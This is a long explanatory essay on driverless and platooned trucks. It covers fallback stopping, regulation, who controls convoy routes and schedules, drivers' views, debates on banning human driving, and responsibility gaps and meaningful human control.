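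However, if the leader stops immediately, a person is within walking distance. They could look at a tyre, put out a fire or direct traffic, which nobody can do for a truck driving alone.

Remote staff can make some decisions for the lead truck. They might use the truck's cameras to confirm that a police officer is waving it through, or tell it which exit to take. Waabi lets remote staff give such high-level guidance but leaves steering and braking to the computer on board, because the radio link causes delays. At 100 km/h, a truck travels 14 metres during a half-second delay, and a weak signal could make the delay much longer.

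Remote assistance works only if the truck can wait safely for advice. One remote worker might look after many trucks when few of them need help, but dozens could need it at once in a snowstorm. The haulier then needs either more staff than on a normal day or trucks that can wait somewhere safe until a worker is free.

### When the truck stops in its lane

Stopping is the simplest way to keep a faulty truck from hitting something, but other vehicles may then hit the truck. A truck stopped in its lane is directly in their path, and Lu and colleagues warn that even one on the shoulder endangers other motorists.

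Drivers don't always notice stationary traffic. Lu's list of crashes includes one on an Alabama motorway in June 2021, when a truck driver failed to react to a queue. A loaded truck travelling at 80 km/h needs about 83 metres to stop if its driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s². The driver may not see that far in thick fog, which might also be the reason the driverless truck stopped.

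The danger also lasts as long as the truck stays there. If 1,000 vehicles an hour use the lane, a truck that waits half an hour for recovery makes 500 of them stop or swerve around it. Judging the manoeuvre only by how gently the truck stops would miss most of this risk. Continuing slowly to a lay-by may be safer, even with a fault, if the remaining brakes and steering are dependable.

Bad weather is a further problem because, unlike a mechanical fault, it affects many trucks at once. A sudden snowstorm could put every driverless truck on a road outside its operating conditions within minutes. Even if stopping is the safe choice for each truck, two hundred stopped trucks could block the road for snowploughs and ambulances. Fleet operators can reduce this risk by keeping trucks at the depot when the forecast is poor.

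When a truck stops on the shoulder in the United States, federal rules require its driver to put out warning triangles or flares within 10 minutes. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so in October 2025 the truck-safety regulator FMCSA gave Aurora a waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The lights start working at once, but triangles placed further back warn approaching drivers earlier, especially when the truck has stopped just beyond a bend.

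### Permission to run without a driver

Chinese authorities have mostly given permission route by route. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Launches Unmanned Autonomous Driving Tests on Expressways and Highways* (2025) announced that tests on the capital's motorways no longer needed a safety officer in the driver's seat. Approving routes one at a time lets officials begin with roads they know well, but it works poorly for long-distance freight. In China Daily's *Driverless trucks show way of future transport*, the engineer Zhang Xiang says authorities find it difficult to manage trucks that cross several provinces. Pony.ai needed permission covering Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei for a single expressway.

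On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those with no human fallback. It puts more weight on the manufacturer's evidence than Regulation 157, which sets exact limits. The manufacturer must present a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by tests, that the system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will drive. The manufacturer must also have a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, and must monitor and report problems once vehicles are on the road. If there is nobody to take over, the vehicle must stop safely by itself.

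This suits driverless trucks better than a fixed countdown, because the safest place to stop depends on the road. It is also harder for the authorities to check. An inspector can easily measure whether a car waits 10 seconds, but has to judge whether a manufacturer has thought of enough ways for a truck to fail.

The regulation was adopted under a 1958 treaty, which allows it to take effect no earlier than six months after the UN notifies the member countries, and only if no more than a fifth of them object. It therefore can't apply before late December 2026, and early 2027 is more likely. Each country still decides whether its traffic law allows a vehicle with no driver. Neither China nor the United States belongs to the treaty, so the regulation will not directly govern most of the trucks that now drive themselves.

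American states decide whether driverless trucks may use their roads, and Texas, for instance, allows them. The federal government sets rules for hauliers that operate between states. Many of these rules are still written for a driver who can inspect the load, keep a log of working hours and put out warning triangles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) has been working since 2019 to adapt them. In 2023 it asked for comments on how it should oversee remote assistants and whether hauliers should have to notify it before running driverless trucks. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2025, would let driverless trucks operate across state lines with nobody aboard.

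The Teamsters, the union that represents many American truck drivers, want a trained person to stay in the cab to keep trucks safe and protect jobs. California's legislature passed bills to require this in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Such a law would eliminate almost all the savings on wages. It would also bring back the problem of keeping someone alert for hours with nothing to do.

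## Deciding who chooses the route, the speed and the convoy

On an ordinary trip, truck drivers make many of the choices about route and timetable themselves or settle them with the haulier. In a convoy, other people or software can make these choices and also decide which truck the driver follows. A law that requires a person in the cab does not give that person a say in these decisions, even if they are free to brake at any moment.

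| Choice | Ordinary trip | Convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to join | Does not arise | Driver, or an employer who makes it a condition of the job |
| Whom to follow | Driver | Matching service, or chance |
| Place in the line | Does not arise | Order of arrival, or software that compares the trucks' brakes |
| Departure time | Haulier and driver | Planner, to suit the other trucks |
| Route | Haulier or driver | Planner or lead driver |
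| Speed | Driver, within the limit | Lead driver, or the slowest truck |
| Whether to override the system | Driver | Depends on the design |

Truck drivers have never had complete control over their driving. Calvert and colleagues list several people who already exert control from outside the cab, including company planners, road authorities that restrict lanes and speeds, and police at the scene of an accident. In a convoy, decisions must also take account of other trucks, which may belong to a competitor.

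### How planners put convoys together

*Large-Scale Vehicle Platooning* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for scheduling convoys and describes how the parts of a scheduling system would fit together. The trucks in a convoy coordinate their speeds among themselves. Roadside controllers recommend speeds for places such as traffic lights. A central server forms the convoys. Each truck sends it the details of a trip, and the server replies with a route on which the truck can join others.

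The server's task grows quickly with the number of trucks. Ten trucks can form 45 pairs and a thousand can form 499,500. Each pair could meet at many places and times. Finding the best plan can take too long, so planners often use shortcuts that pick whatever looks best at each step. These usually produce a good plan fast, but it is hard to know how much worse that plan is than the best one.

Trucks can also look for convoy partners without a central planner. In one motorway comparison that Hou and colleagues cite, this worked slightly less well than central planning and made vehicles adjust their speed more often. If this holds more widely, hauliers could get most of the benefit of central planning without giving a central server control over their trips.

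Either way, somebody has to wait, slow down or take a detour. If two trucks travel 200 miles of motorway together, a 4% fuel saving is worth $7.71 for the pair at ATRI's average fuel cost of 48.2 cents a mile. A driver costs $1.028 a mile in wages and benefits, or about $51 an hour at an average of 50 miles an hour. If one driver waits nine minutes for the other, the lost time costs as much as the pair saves. A detour of 3.3 miles by one truck would also cancel the saving.

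A truck that lets its partner catch up loses as much time by slowing down as by stopping in a lay-by. If the partner is 5 km behind and keeps to 80 km/h, the truck in front loses 3.75 minutes.

The calculation changes greatly if the following truck needs no driver. Removing one driver for 200 miles saves about $206, enough to pay another driver to wait four hours, excluding the cost of the idle truck. Planners would then have a strong financial reason to make drivers wait. Drivers paid by the mile might earn nothing for that time unless their contracts covered it.

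### Sharing the savings and the data

Because the truck in front saves the least fuel, its owner may want payment for leading. At HelmUK's estimated savings of 1.6% for the leader and 5.9% for the second truck, the follower would have to pay the leader about $2 on the 200-mile trip to equalise their savings. Hauliers could settle such small sums automatically or take turns at the front. A large haulier can avoid the problem by forming convoys from its own trucks, which a firm with three trucks can rarely do.

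Planning also requires hauliers to reveal where their trucks are going. A competitor who saw a year of these trips could work out who a haulier's customers are and how often they order. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert panel appointed by the transport minister, held that vehicle owners and users should decide whether to pass on their data, and that this choice is voluntary only if they have a serious alternative. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report for the European Commission, likewise calls for users to have more choice than a take-it-or-leave-it form.

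For convoys, a serious alternative might be to share less data. A matching service needs the stretch of motorway a truck will use and the approximate time, but not the customer's address. It also needs some data about the truck, since a sensible order of trucks in the convoy depends on their brakes.

### An exit the followers did not choose

In Calvert and colleagues' hypothetical convoy to the seaport, the trucks follow the leader off at an early exit unless their own drivers notice and take the wheel. The researchers accept that this design may be reasonable if somebody chooses it deliberately, but they object to an employer who overlooks it when assigning blame. They also see a safety problem, because an unexpected turn can lead some drivers to follow and others to pull out within a few seconds of each other.

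Earlier notice would solve much of this. If the lead truck announced its exit by radio 1 km ahead, the drivers behind it would have 45 seconds to respond at 80 km/h. That is longer than the slowest driver needed in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried takeover experiment. Each truck could also compare the leader's new route with its own and alert its driver only if the two differed.

The designer still has to decide what happens when a driver doesn't answer. The truck could follow the leader by default, but it may then end up in the wrong town. To keep to its own route instead, it must be able to drive safely without a leader, which some driverless followers cannot do. This problem hardly arises in a basic supported platoon, because the following drivers steer and must take the exit themselves.

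The announcement should not become a request for permission, because a lead driver who sees smoke ahead needs to be able to leave the motorway immediately.

### Two roads and 100 cars

A planner who directs all the traffic in a region can sometimes save time that drivers choosing for themselves cannot. The economist Arthur Pigou described a problem of this kind in 1920. In a simple version, 100 cars can take either of two roads to the same town. Road A always takes 60 minutes. Road B takes 0.6 minutes for every car on it, so it takes 6 minutes with 10 cars and 60 minutes with 100.

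If drivers choose freely, they all end up on B. B takes less than 60 minutes as long as at least one car is on A, and exactly 60 once every car is on B. Nobody can then save time by switching to A, but B is no longer faster than A.

Now suppose a planner puts n cars on B and the rest on A. The total time for all the drivers, in minutes, is

total = 60 × (100 − n) + 0.6 × n²

The average travel time is lowest, at 45 minutes, when n is 50. Cars on B then take 30 minutes and cars on A take 60.

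Each driver on A would still gain by disobeying. With one more car, B would take 30.6 minutes, so the driver who switched would save 29.4 minutes. But the 50 drivers already on B would each lose 0.6 minutes, or 30 minutes in total, which is slightly more than the one driver would save.

The planner's order makes nobody slower than free choice does. Drivers on A take 60 minutes either way, and drivers on B save 30 minutes. Its drawback is that only half the drivers benefit, and the other half can see that.

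Taking turns would be the simplest remedy. If each driver used A one day and B the next, everybody would average 45 minutes. This works for commuters who make the same trip every day, but less well for somebody driving to a hospital on a day when they are assigned A.

A toll would leave the choice with the drivers. If all the drivers valued their time equally and the toll on B were worth 30 minutes of it, 50 would choose B. The planner could then share the money among all 100, giving each the equivalent of 15 minutes. Drivers on B would travel for 30 minutes, pay the equivalent of 30 and get 15 back. Drivers on A would travel for 60 minutes and get 15 back. Both groups would therefore lose the equivalent of 45 minutes. In practice people value time differently and have different amounts of money, so poorer drivers would take A more often, though they would receive a payment for doing so.

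The planner does not need everybody to obey, either.

| Cars that agree to take A | Time on B | Average for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 min | 60 min |
| 20 | 48 min | 50.4 min |
| 40 | 36 min | 45.6 min |
| 50 | 30 min | 45 min |

If 40 drivers volunteer, the whole group gets 96% of the possible saving, even if the other 60 do as they like. This makes compulsion harder to justify on grounds of efficiency. It also gives a stronger reason to pay the volunteers, who spend 60 minutes on the road while those who refuse spend 36.

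Quicker journeys may attract more cars, which would use up some of the time saved. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, expect central services to spread driverless cars over the road network, but they also cite an estimate that such cars could increase travel by up to 14% by serving people who cannot easily drive now. They also describe a possible system in which cars bid in an electronic auction for the right to cross a junction. People in a hurry could then pay to go first, but rich people could afford to do so every day.

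Central control also requires somebody to know where every vehicle is. The Ethics Commission called such control ethically questionable if it cannot safely rule out total surveillance and tampering with the vehicles' controls. In that case, the commission held, no gain in convenience or safety would justify the loss of freedom. A toll on road B would produce the same traffic in this example as a planner who assigns routes, and it would be less intrusive. The planner must know each car's destination, but collecting the toll requires only a record of who used the road.

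### What Dutch truck drivers expect to lose

For *The long road to automated trucking*, Bhoopalam, van den Berg and colleagues asked 25 drivers at Dutch truck stops about convoys, or platoons. The drivers met in five groups of four to seven between May 2019 and February 2020. None had driven in a platoon, so they discussed three arrangements described on slides: all the drivers stay alert, the following drivers rest, or the following trucks have no driver.

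The drivers valued being their own boss on the road and thought they had already lost some of that freedom. They blamed the digital tachograph, which records their speed, driving time and breaks, because it lets employers watch them constantly. Convoys would tighten their schedules further by adding appointments with other trucks. One driver called this "again a piece of freedom that you have to hand in".

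Several of their worries were about pay. If a driver could rest in a moving truck, the employer might count that as the daily break and expect a longer working day. If drivers left their trucks when a convoy formed, they would need a van ride to the next job and might not be paid for it. A driver who led three trucks to one customer might have to unload all three. Drivers who live in their cabs during the week also did not want to hand them over to strangers.

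The groups also expected the gains to go to large firms. They thought that some organisation would have to arrange the convoys, and that small hauliers would struggle to afford the equipment and might go out of business.

The drivers were least keen on resting behind another truck, because they would have to trust the driver in front as well as the technology. If they had to trust the technology, they preferred to lead a convoy of driverless trucks, which would be closest to the job they already had. One driver suggested skipping the other two arrangements. The drivers reached much the same conclusion as ENSEMBLE's economists and Daimler, but for different reasons.

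Twenty-five people who agreed to talk at a truck stop cannot represent all drivers, and drivers who tried platooning in other studies became more favourable to it. EDDI's drivers also lost most of their doubts in training. But drivers in a trial mainly learn whether the truck brakes and steers well. The trial cannot reassure them about unpaid waiting, because the organisers pay for the whole shift. A contract that paid for waiting might remove that objection, but better software would not.

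### Cars that overrule the driver

Drivers lose choice more directly when a vehicle overrides them. In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues tested this with 24 people in a car simulator at the equipment maker Bosch.

Each participant drove two routes. On one, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant pulled out, and their car braked and steered to avoid it. On the other, the researchers asked participants to take a photograph and write a message on their phones, so that they missed a sign. At the last moment, the car braked hard and made the turn for them. Half the participants heard only beeps when the car took over, and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

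After the near-collision, 23 of the 24 participants said they would like such a system in their own car. Opinions on the missed turn were mixed. Some liked it because they often lost their way, but one said it felt like an emergency. Many tried to resist by steering the other way or pressing the pedals.

The experiment does not quite show that people accept being overruled for safety but want to choose their own route, because the car was taking participants where they had set out to go. They may have objected to the hard braking, or to the surprise of looking up from a phone in the middle of a turn. A car that gently proposed the turn 300 metres earlier would have been a better test of whether they minded the decision itself.

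Participants' general views did not match their reactions to the near-collision. In a questionnaire about trust and responsibility in general, only eight were willing to hand control to the car in critical situations. Ten said it depended, and six preferred to drive without automation. The public may therefore answer a regulator differently when asked about "giving up control" than when asked about a particular crash.

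The support could also be fragile. Fourteen participants said they would stop using such a system after it made a mistake, and it made none in the experiment. The researchers recruited from Bosch and a university, and nearly all participants rated themselves as keen on technology. Almost everyone wanted a warning before the car took over, but this is often impossible because a car that has time to warn the driver may not need to overrule them.

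Returning control to the driver needs as much thought as taking it away. Some participants who had heard the spoken explanation kept waiting after the danger had passed, and one asked if they were allowed to drive again. In a convoy, that hesitation could leave a truck with nobody steering it.

### What the German ethics commission decided

The Ethics Commission's 2017 rules give a more general answer to who should choose. They helped prepare the way for Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act, according to *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars* (2023).

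The first rule makes safety for all road users the main purpose of automated driving. It also upholds personal autonomy, which the commission describes as people's freedom to act on their own responsibility. Lawmakers should balance each person's freedom to choose against the freedom and safety of others. In its discussion, the commission says autonomous people may also make unreasonable decisions, such as driving faster than an advisory limit. It found "no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom".

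The commission says society may have an ethical duty to introduce more automation, especially systems that prevent collisions, if this reduces harm. But it considers a law forcing people to use fully automated vehicles questionable if the law would make them submit to the technology's requirements and reduce a person to a "mere network element". A general improvement in safety would not be enough to justify such a law.

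The commission's members knew that letting people override the automation could lead to deaths. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, says in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that engineers had told them driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. He still holds that people must be able to switch the automation off.

A driver may be free to take over, but the vehicle may not force control on them. The commission wants software that makes abrupt handovers virtually unnecessary and vehicles that reach a safe condition by themselves in an emergency. It must also be clear at every moment who is responsible for driving, with a stored record of each handover. By these standards, the truck that gave its driver 1.5 seconds before the work zone was badly designed, even though the driver was technically free to steer.

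The commission is less convincing on tired drivers. It accepts reminders to take a break but is wary of vehicles that issue commands, for instance by refusing to start until the driver has rested. It says people must keep the right to decide whether to drive while tired, although it allows that a legislature might weigh the matter. But a tired driver endangers other people, so the commission's own rule about balancing freedom against others' safety favours limiting that right. The case for commands is stronger still in trucks, whose drivers must take breaks by law.

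An automated truck may stay behind a broken-down car to avoid crossing a solid line, even when any sensible driver would cross it. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest changing the rule, allowing the vehicle to break it in some circumstances, or handing over to a person who can decide. The last option keeps a human choice, but it works only if the truck can wait safely while the person looks at the road.

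### Whether to ban human driving

Sparrow and Howard reach a much more radical conclusion than the commission. They argue that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not agreed to it. Once a driverless car endangers other people less than a human driver does, anyone who takes the wheel adds an unnecessary risk. The law already forbids drunk driving for a similar reason. They conclude that the law should eventually forbid human driving, and also that selling driverless cars is unethical until the cars are safer than human drivers.

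They expect the change to be gradual. People keep their cars for about a decade, so a government might first require new cars to have no manual controls, or forbid manual driving in cars that can drive themselves. Courts and insurers might also discourage manual driving by making it expensive.

Bhargava and Berkey (2016) come to a similar conclusion in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They compare a ban on new manually driven vehicles with compulsory vaccination, which also limits a personal choice to protect other people. The German commission also made a comparison with vaccination, but only to defend programming cars to reduce the number of victims in a crash. It did not think the comparison justified making people use the cars.

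Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also favour banning manual driving from regular traffic. They argue that the risk drivers impose on one another is too large to ignore, and that people do not accept such a risk without some compensation. On this view, today's drivers can accept the risk because they all need to get around. That reason is weaker if a machine could provide the same transport more safely and enjoyment is the only extra benefit of driving by hand. Müller and Gogoll still take that enjoyment seriously, and they end with a compromise for people who love driving.

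One difficulty is defining "safer than a human driver". Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes. Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes and that everyone drives the same distance. The table shows how many of every 100 current crashes would remain.

| Who must use a driverless car | Machine 30% safer than the average driver | Machine 60% safer than the average driver |
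|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 40 |
| Only the riskiest tenth | 57 | 54 |

While machines drive worse than careful people, a general ban on human driving would cause more crashes than a rule aimed only at dangerous drivers, because it would replace the careful drivers too. Once machines drive better than careful people, the general ban would prevent more crashes. Sparrow and Howard think that machines will soon pass from the first stage to the second, making the problem short-lived. Lawmakers would still need to know which stage machines had reached, and it is difficult to identify the riskiest drivers before they crash.

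Lower speed limits and compulsory speed limiters would save lives too, so anyone persuaded by Sparrow and Howard's comparison with drunk driving should probably support speed limiters as well. Sparrow and Howard admit that the public tolerates the extra risk of doing without these measures. They reply that people will see a speed limiter as a restriction and a driverless car as an improvement, because it frees them from driving. That may predict public opinion well, but it doesn't explain why one avoidable risk is wrong and the other acceptable.

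*A duty to use autonomous vehicles* also objects that showing it is right to use a self-driving car is not enough to show that everyone must, because a duty makes every alternative wrong. It adds that a claim limiting freedom this much needs extraordinary evidence.

The strongest practical alternative to banning human driving is a car like the one in the Bosch simulator, which lets a person drive but intervenes before a crash. If it prevented most of the harm that human drivers do to others, there would be little reason left for a ban. But it would have to deal with mistakes as they happened, while a car that always drives itself can avoid many of those situations.

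Where human drivers share the road with automated cars, Sparrow and Howard expect people to learn that the automated cars always give way, and to cut in front of them. Banning human drivers would not stop people from taking advantage of this, because pedestrians could still step out in front of a car that they trusted to stop. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) observes that the strategies proposed for coordinating road users all damage something people value, such as safety, democracy or accountability.

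The debate looks different for freight, because few people would defend a truck driver's right to endanger others for pleasure, and employees already follow their employer's instructions about where to go. The commission's worry about reducing people to parts of a network still applies when a server sets a driver's breaks, speed and convoy partners. But employment contracts and working-time rules are more likely to provide remedies than a general right to drive.

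### Speed assistance that drivers can override

The European Union already uses a compromise between advice and compulsion. A 2019 regulation has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024. The system gets the speed limit from road signs, a digital map or both. If the driver exceeds the limit, it warns them, pushes the accelerator back against their foot or gently reduces the power.

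The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, which matters when the camera has misread a sign or the driver needs a little more speed to finish overtaking. The driver can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the vehicle starts. Exceeding the limit therefore takes a small deliberate effort that obeying it does not.

Such a system will prevent fewer crashes than a limiter that nobody can override, because the drivers most determined to speed can ignore it. Heavy trucks in the EU have a fixed limiter, set at 90 km/h. Both rules make sense because a wrong reading of a local speed limit could be dangerous if the driver had to obey it, while a truck almost never needs to exceed 90 km/h.

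A matching service for convoys could follow the softer rule by proposing a partner and a meeting time by default, letting the driver decline with one button, and asking again on the next trip. The routing example suggests that many drivers can refuse and the planner can still achieve most of the time savings. But drivers would have little choice if the haulier cut their pay for declining, so a regulator would have to check their contracts as well as the software.

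Leaving a moving convoy needs a stricter rule. A driver who has been resting 10 metres behind another truck should be able to decide to leave, but not to take the wheel at that distance. The truck should widen the gap and confirm that the driver is alert before handing over the steering.

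## Assigning responsibility for what a convoy does

After an ordinary truck crash, investigators start with the person who was steering. In a convoy, the lead driver may have chosen the lane, an engineer may have set the gap between trucks, and a planner may have picked the departure time. The convoy may kill someone even if all three did their jobs properly.

### Harm that nobody could have prevented

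Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, who has control depends on the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something else. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

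Machines that learn while they work disrupt this arrangement, because no manual can describe behaviour the machine has not yet learned. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which its manufacturer could not have predicted. Such a machine improves by trial and error, so its makers cannot remove all the errors without also removing the learning. Society must either give up these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

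A platoon's speed controller follows a fixed formula, so it is not a learning machine in this sense. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that gaps also arise without learning, because many people each contribute a little. Large companies and government departments had this problem long before computers. Automated driving adds software suppliers, data providers and standards bodies, and a convoy of different makes multiplies the number of contributors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap.

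| What is missing | How it might happen in a convoy |
|---|---|
| Someone to blame | Everyone involved has a good excuse for an avoidable crash |
| An explanation between people | A lead driver cannot tell a colleague why the third truck braked |
| An explanation to the public | A road agency relies on a supplier's secret software to approve convoys |
| Someone who sees prevention as their job | Engineers and drivers each assume that the other is watching for roadworks |

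A company can fix the last of these before anyone is hurt, so it matters most to a designer.

### Accepting the gap, or paying without blame

Simpson and Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that some deaths caused by machines may be nobody's fault. They are writing about weapons, but they start with the example of a bridge. If someone drives a 7-ton truck across a bridge with a 5-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger would have done more good elsewhere.

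Designers make a similar choice when they set the gap between two trucks. A haulier who lets the brakes wear out is to blame for a resulting crash, and so is a designer who ignores known differences in braking between trucks. But if the designer allowed a sensible margin and an extremely rare combination of faults exceeded it, there may be nobody to blame.

Simpson and Müller accept the gap only if the people exposed to the machine are safer than they would be without it and its makers reduce the remaining risk as far as technology allows. Others sometimes summarise this position as accepting the gap when the benefits are large, which is a weaker requirement. Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to show why the total number of deaths is not enough. In it, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die.

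| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| Protect 19 million at the expense of 1 million | 1 in 19 million for most, 1 in 100,000 for the rest | 11 |

The last policy saves the most lives, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of the others. Driverless following trucks could have the same defect. Truck drivers would be safer because they would no longer be aboard, but the short gaps between trucks might put drivers joining the motorway in more danger. On this view, a fall in total deaths would not justify the added danger to those drivers.

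Lawmakers can also require someone to pay compensation without proof that anyone was at fault. This helps victims, who would otherwise have to find out which of several computers made the mistake. It is also compatible with Simpson and Müller's view, since they accept that a drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect without deserving blame. Some lawyers have proposed treating the machine itself as a legal person, but a truck has no money, so a company would still have to fund the payments.

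Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to relying on liability rules alone. Paying a victim does not ensure that anyone understands the system or feels obliged to prevent the next crash. Insurance premiums give hauliers a reason to be careful, but insurers have little evidence for setting those premiums until a new kind of convoy has had some crashes.

### The two tests of meaningful human control

The theory of meaningful human control is meant to guide the design of systems so that no responsibility gap arises. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew two conditions for such control from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons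 and is their own. A phobia can stop someone from acting on a good reason, and brainwashing can make them act on someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines that people act through.

A system passes their tracking test if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A system can give the right answers in trials and still fail. They describe an image classifier that correctly separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a truck that detects roadworks by their orange cones might pass every trial and then drive into a work zone marked with barriers. To pass the tracking test, the truck would have to respond to whether a lane was open or closed, however the road crew had marked it.

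The system must also behave differently when people, whether or not they are aboard, have reason to want something different. An automated vehicle should follow the traffic rules lawmakers set and some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's private interpretation of them. How reliably it must do so depends on what is at stake. Engineers can also change the road instead of the vehicle, for instance by giving automated vehicles a separate lane so they never meet a cyclist.

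The tracing test requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

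One person should have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Similarly, before the crash at the work zone, the lead driver was in charge of the convoy but wrongly expected it to change lanes by itself.

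Users therefore have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do their job, as a pilot does before a flight. Designers must make that check possible. For example, the driver of a following truck must be able to find out how hard it will brake by itself.

### From a driver's intention to a society's values

People's reasons range from wanting to brake now to believing that roads should be safe. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020), in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, developed the tracking test for cars that switch between human and automated driving. The resulting scale, which Calvert and colleagues use for platoons, orders reasons by how closely they are connected to what the vehicle does.

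| Kind of reason | Example in a convoy | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Brake now | Driver |
| Plan | Reach the port by six o'clock | Driver or fleet planner |
| Norm | Leave room for drivers joining the motorway | Lawmakers, road authority |
| Value | Do not endanger others to save fuel | Society |

Distant reasons affect a truck through nearer ones. Concern for safety may lead to a law on following distance, which leads a designer to choose a longer gap, which makes the truck brake earlier. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, gives the example of a software update that makes a vehicle drive extra cautiously, with a lower top speed and more distance from others. An official or engineer who has never been in the truck may therefore have more influence over its braking than the person in the seat.

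Distant reasons also change more slowly. The plan to reach the port lasts all day, while a driver's intentions change from second to second. Plans and norms are therefore easier to build into software in advance and to check after a crash.

### Applying the tests to a platoon

The table applies both tests to the people around a convoy. The following driver in it steers 0.8 seconds behind the truck ahead.

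| Party | Does the convoy respond to their reasons? | Do they understand it and know that they must answer for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead driver | Yes for speed and route, but not for a sudden problem beside the fourth truck | Only with training, and with clear rules on which trucks they answer for |
| Following driver | To the steering wheel, but not in time in an emergency | Knows who is responsible, but may not know the system's limits |
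| Designer | Yes, within the operating conditions | Understands the system, but may assume that drivers answer for it |
| Fleet operator | Yes for timetable and partners | Knows it must answer for its trucks, but may not know their technical limits |
| Road authority | Only if the trucks recognise its signs, markings and closures | Knows the road, but may not know what the trucks' sensors need |

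The following driver cannot control the outcome, even while holding the wheel and knowing that they are legally responsible. In the earlier braking example, a driver at this gap had 0.43 seconds to react, so an intention to stop would come too late to make a difference.

The same driver may have little control over the route if the truck also steers itself. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018) discuss an earlier version of the missed-exit case in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*. They argue that even the drivers who grabbed the wheel and arrived on time were partly lucky, because their trucks responded to the wheel that time but would not have followed their plan if they had looked away.

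They propose more automation as the remedy, which they admit sounds paradoxical. If a truck automatically left the leader when their routes differed, its driver would have less to do but more control over where the truck went.

By the same reasoning, a truck with nobody aboard could pass both tests. It would have to follow the planner's route, obey the road authority's closures, recognise the limits of its operating conditions and stop safely when it reached them. Someone would also have to know those limits and expect to be held responsible for what the truck does. This person might be a safety manager at the haulier with the power to take the fleet off the road. A manager who needed a sales director's permission to stop the trucks after learning of a braking fault would not be enough.

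The road authority is the easiest party to overlook. Calvert and colleagues want consistent road layouts and definitions of operating conditions, because a truck designed for one country's lane markings may drive through several countries. An authority that repaints a junction may not know that the change has put the junction outside a truck's operating conditions.

### Problems with the theory

Neither test has a unit of measurement. Engineers can measure a gap in metres, but they have no agreed way to measure how well a truck responds to people's reasons, or to decide whose reasons count. Calvert and colleagues make the tracing test more concrete by asking whether a driver can physically respond in time, knows how the system works, knows what is morally expected, and realises who is responsible. Takeover experiments show whether drivers can respond in time, and an exam could test their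 knowledge of the system, but moral understanding is harder to score.

The score for each question can also look better than the combined score. Suppose 95% of drivers can respond in time, 80% know the system's limits and 90% know that they are responsible. If these are independent, only about 68% meet all three conditions. A haulier that reported each figure separately might not notice that nearly a third of its drivers fail at least one condition.

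Work on measuring meaningful human control continues at Delft University of Technology, where much of the theory originated. Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, is about putting the theory into practice. But there is still no accepted score that a regulator could write into a rule.

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* objects that it is morally problematic to build systems that follow whatever reasons people happen to have, and that systems must follow the reasons people ought to act on. For example, a convoy could respond perfectly to a haulier who cares only about arriving early, and drive much too close to the cars around it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends, since control is necessary for good behaviour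 but does not guarantee it. They add that the test for meaningful human control already includes a moral judgement, because somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant. That is a fair reply, but two inspectors with different values could then disagree about whether the same truck passes.

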